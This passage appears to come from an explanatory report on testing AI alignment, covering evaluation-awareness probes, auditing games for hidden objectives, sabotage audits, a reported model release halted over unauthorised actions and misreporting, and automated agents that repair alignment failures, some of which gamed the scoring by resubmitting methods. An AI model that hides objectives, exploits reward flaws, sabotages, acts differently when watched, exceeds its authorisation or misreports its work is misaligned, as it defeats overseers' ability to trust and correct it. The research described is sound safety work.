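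Researchers have measured what models represent internally and what they can report. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used probes on the activations of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, and found a layer in every model where the probe scored above 0.7. This score is the probability that the probe ranks a random test prompt above a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models therefore hold some information about whether a prompt is a test, though a probe can't show that they use it.

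*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well leading models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models often could, but their scores depended heavily on the method. Which model had produced the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the measurements, and could change which model ranked as most aware. A way of asking that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another, so a low score may mean that the tester asked in the wrong way.

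Models that recognise a test don't always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on the recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Whether a model mentions the test is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it noticed the test or changed its behaviour because of it.

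A tester can try to remove the effect of the model recognizing a test, or keep the model from recognizing it. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, but anyone who can talk to the model can make the tests more realistic. In the automated tool Petri, one model invents a scenario and leads the tested model through it, and another judges the result. Invented scenarios can look contrived, so *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from transcripts of real coding sessions and has the tested model continue them.

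A tester can safely measure whether a model can tell staged opportunities from real ones. If it can't, its good behaviour in staged cases is much better evidence of how it will behave in real ones.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A principal who suspects that a model learned the wrong target may not know which one to test for. Auditing experiments recreate this problem by having one group train a model to hide an objective and another group look for it. In a 2025 experiment, three of four human teams discovered that a model was exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, so researchers now often use AI investigators.

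In AuditBench, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers had trained the models not to confess. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best added tool. With that tool, a helper model writes the beginnings of many texts, and the tested model continues them as plain text instead of answering as an assistant.

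Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped on some models but did worse overall than the best text-based tools. Steering a model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the model confessed to faults it didn't have and the investigator followed false leads. Success also depended on how the models had learned their behaviour. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. On these, the investigator averaged 22.2% across all tools.

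These rates show how much an audit that finds nothing should reassure a principal. Suppose one in five models like this one has a hidden behaviour, and the investigator never raises a false alarm. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of a hidden behaviour from 20% to about 10% if the investigator's success rate is 58%, but only to about 16% if it is 22.2%.

Some audits can find a cue the tester would not have guessed. A few AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation. When the investigator used a tool that made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator could then test how the model treated such users, and it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

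In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) publicly replicated the model from the 2025 game. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents about quirks in a scoring system, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films, and rewarded the model for exploiting all but five of the quirks. The model exploited those five as well. This is the kind of evidence a principal needs, because a model that had learned only the rewarded habits would not have exploited the other five quirks.

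After further training to hide the objective, the model almost never revealed it in conversation, even when the questioner already knew it. But an internal feature became active when the model exploited a quirk. The researchers did not run an auditing game, so nobody knows whether that feature would have led investigators to the objective.

Anthropic has also tested its own release procedure. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless ones. A human auditor with an automated assistant identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated assistant alone exposed only one saboteur. It had usually flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised and averaged roughly 2,100 of them. The human found the evidence by reading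 the highest-scoring transcripts. None of the saboteurs had been trained to hide from an audit, so the result is encouraging mainly for catching careless saboteurs.

### Checks at the laboratories

AI companies describe some of their tests in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 describes audits that start from real internal coding sessions, which is one way to make tests less contrived. Anthropic also reported in 2026 that an outside evaluator had declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator didn't trust the results.

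In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and sometimes misreported what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper's report didn't name.

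Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but that OpenAI's decision involved weighing this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. OpenAI presumably wanted a model that persists and also stays within its instructions, but the training increased persistence without making the model follow its instructions closely enough. The tests caught this before release, but without published rates, outsiders can't judge how large the problem was or how likely the tests were to miss it.

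### Repairing a named failure

When developers have a good test for a failure, AI systems can now do much of the work of repairing it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave this work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and exploiting a proxy for what the user wants. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared the results.

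Each failure had three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. With three benchmarks, closing 50%, 50% and 0% of the gaps gives an ordinary average of 33%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0, which is 0. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving on only two benchmarks. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly harmed general ability.

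For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods reduced most of the failures in Petri's conversations and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for a single benchmark didn't generalise this way, which supports testing a target in several ways.

The researchers compared the agents with 28 people experienced in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven failures in this comparison, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, which luck tends to inflate.

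A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the study's reported methods came from cheating, though the researchers warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection might succeed in cheating undetected.

In a further test, the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it raised the model's alignment score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples, but the early version had already received some alignment training.

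This is steering by trial and error, since the researchers chose each result in advance and the agents found training that moved the model towards it. But each result was a reduction in a known behaviour, which is compatible with many targets. A diamond machine that learns never to lie to the inspector might want diamonds, or it might want her approval and have learned that lying loses her approval. The study also doesn't test whether the repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

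The agents could search only because someone had already named each failure and built a way to score it. To use the same search to choose an external target, a principal would need a score that is high when the system pursues that target and low when it pursues any rival. The sealed box provides such a score for the rivals in the table, but not for rivals nobody has thought of.
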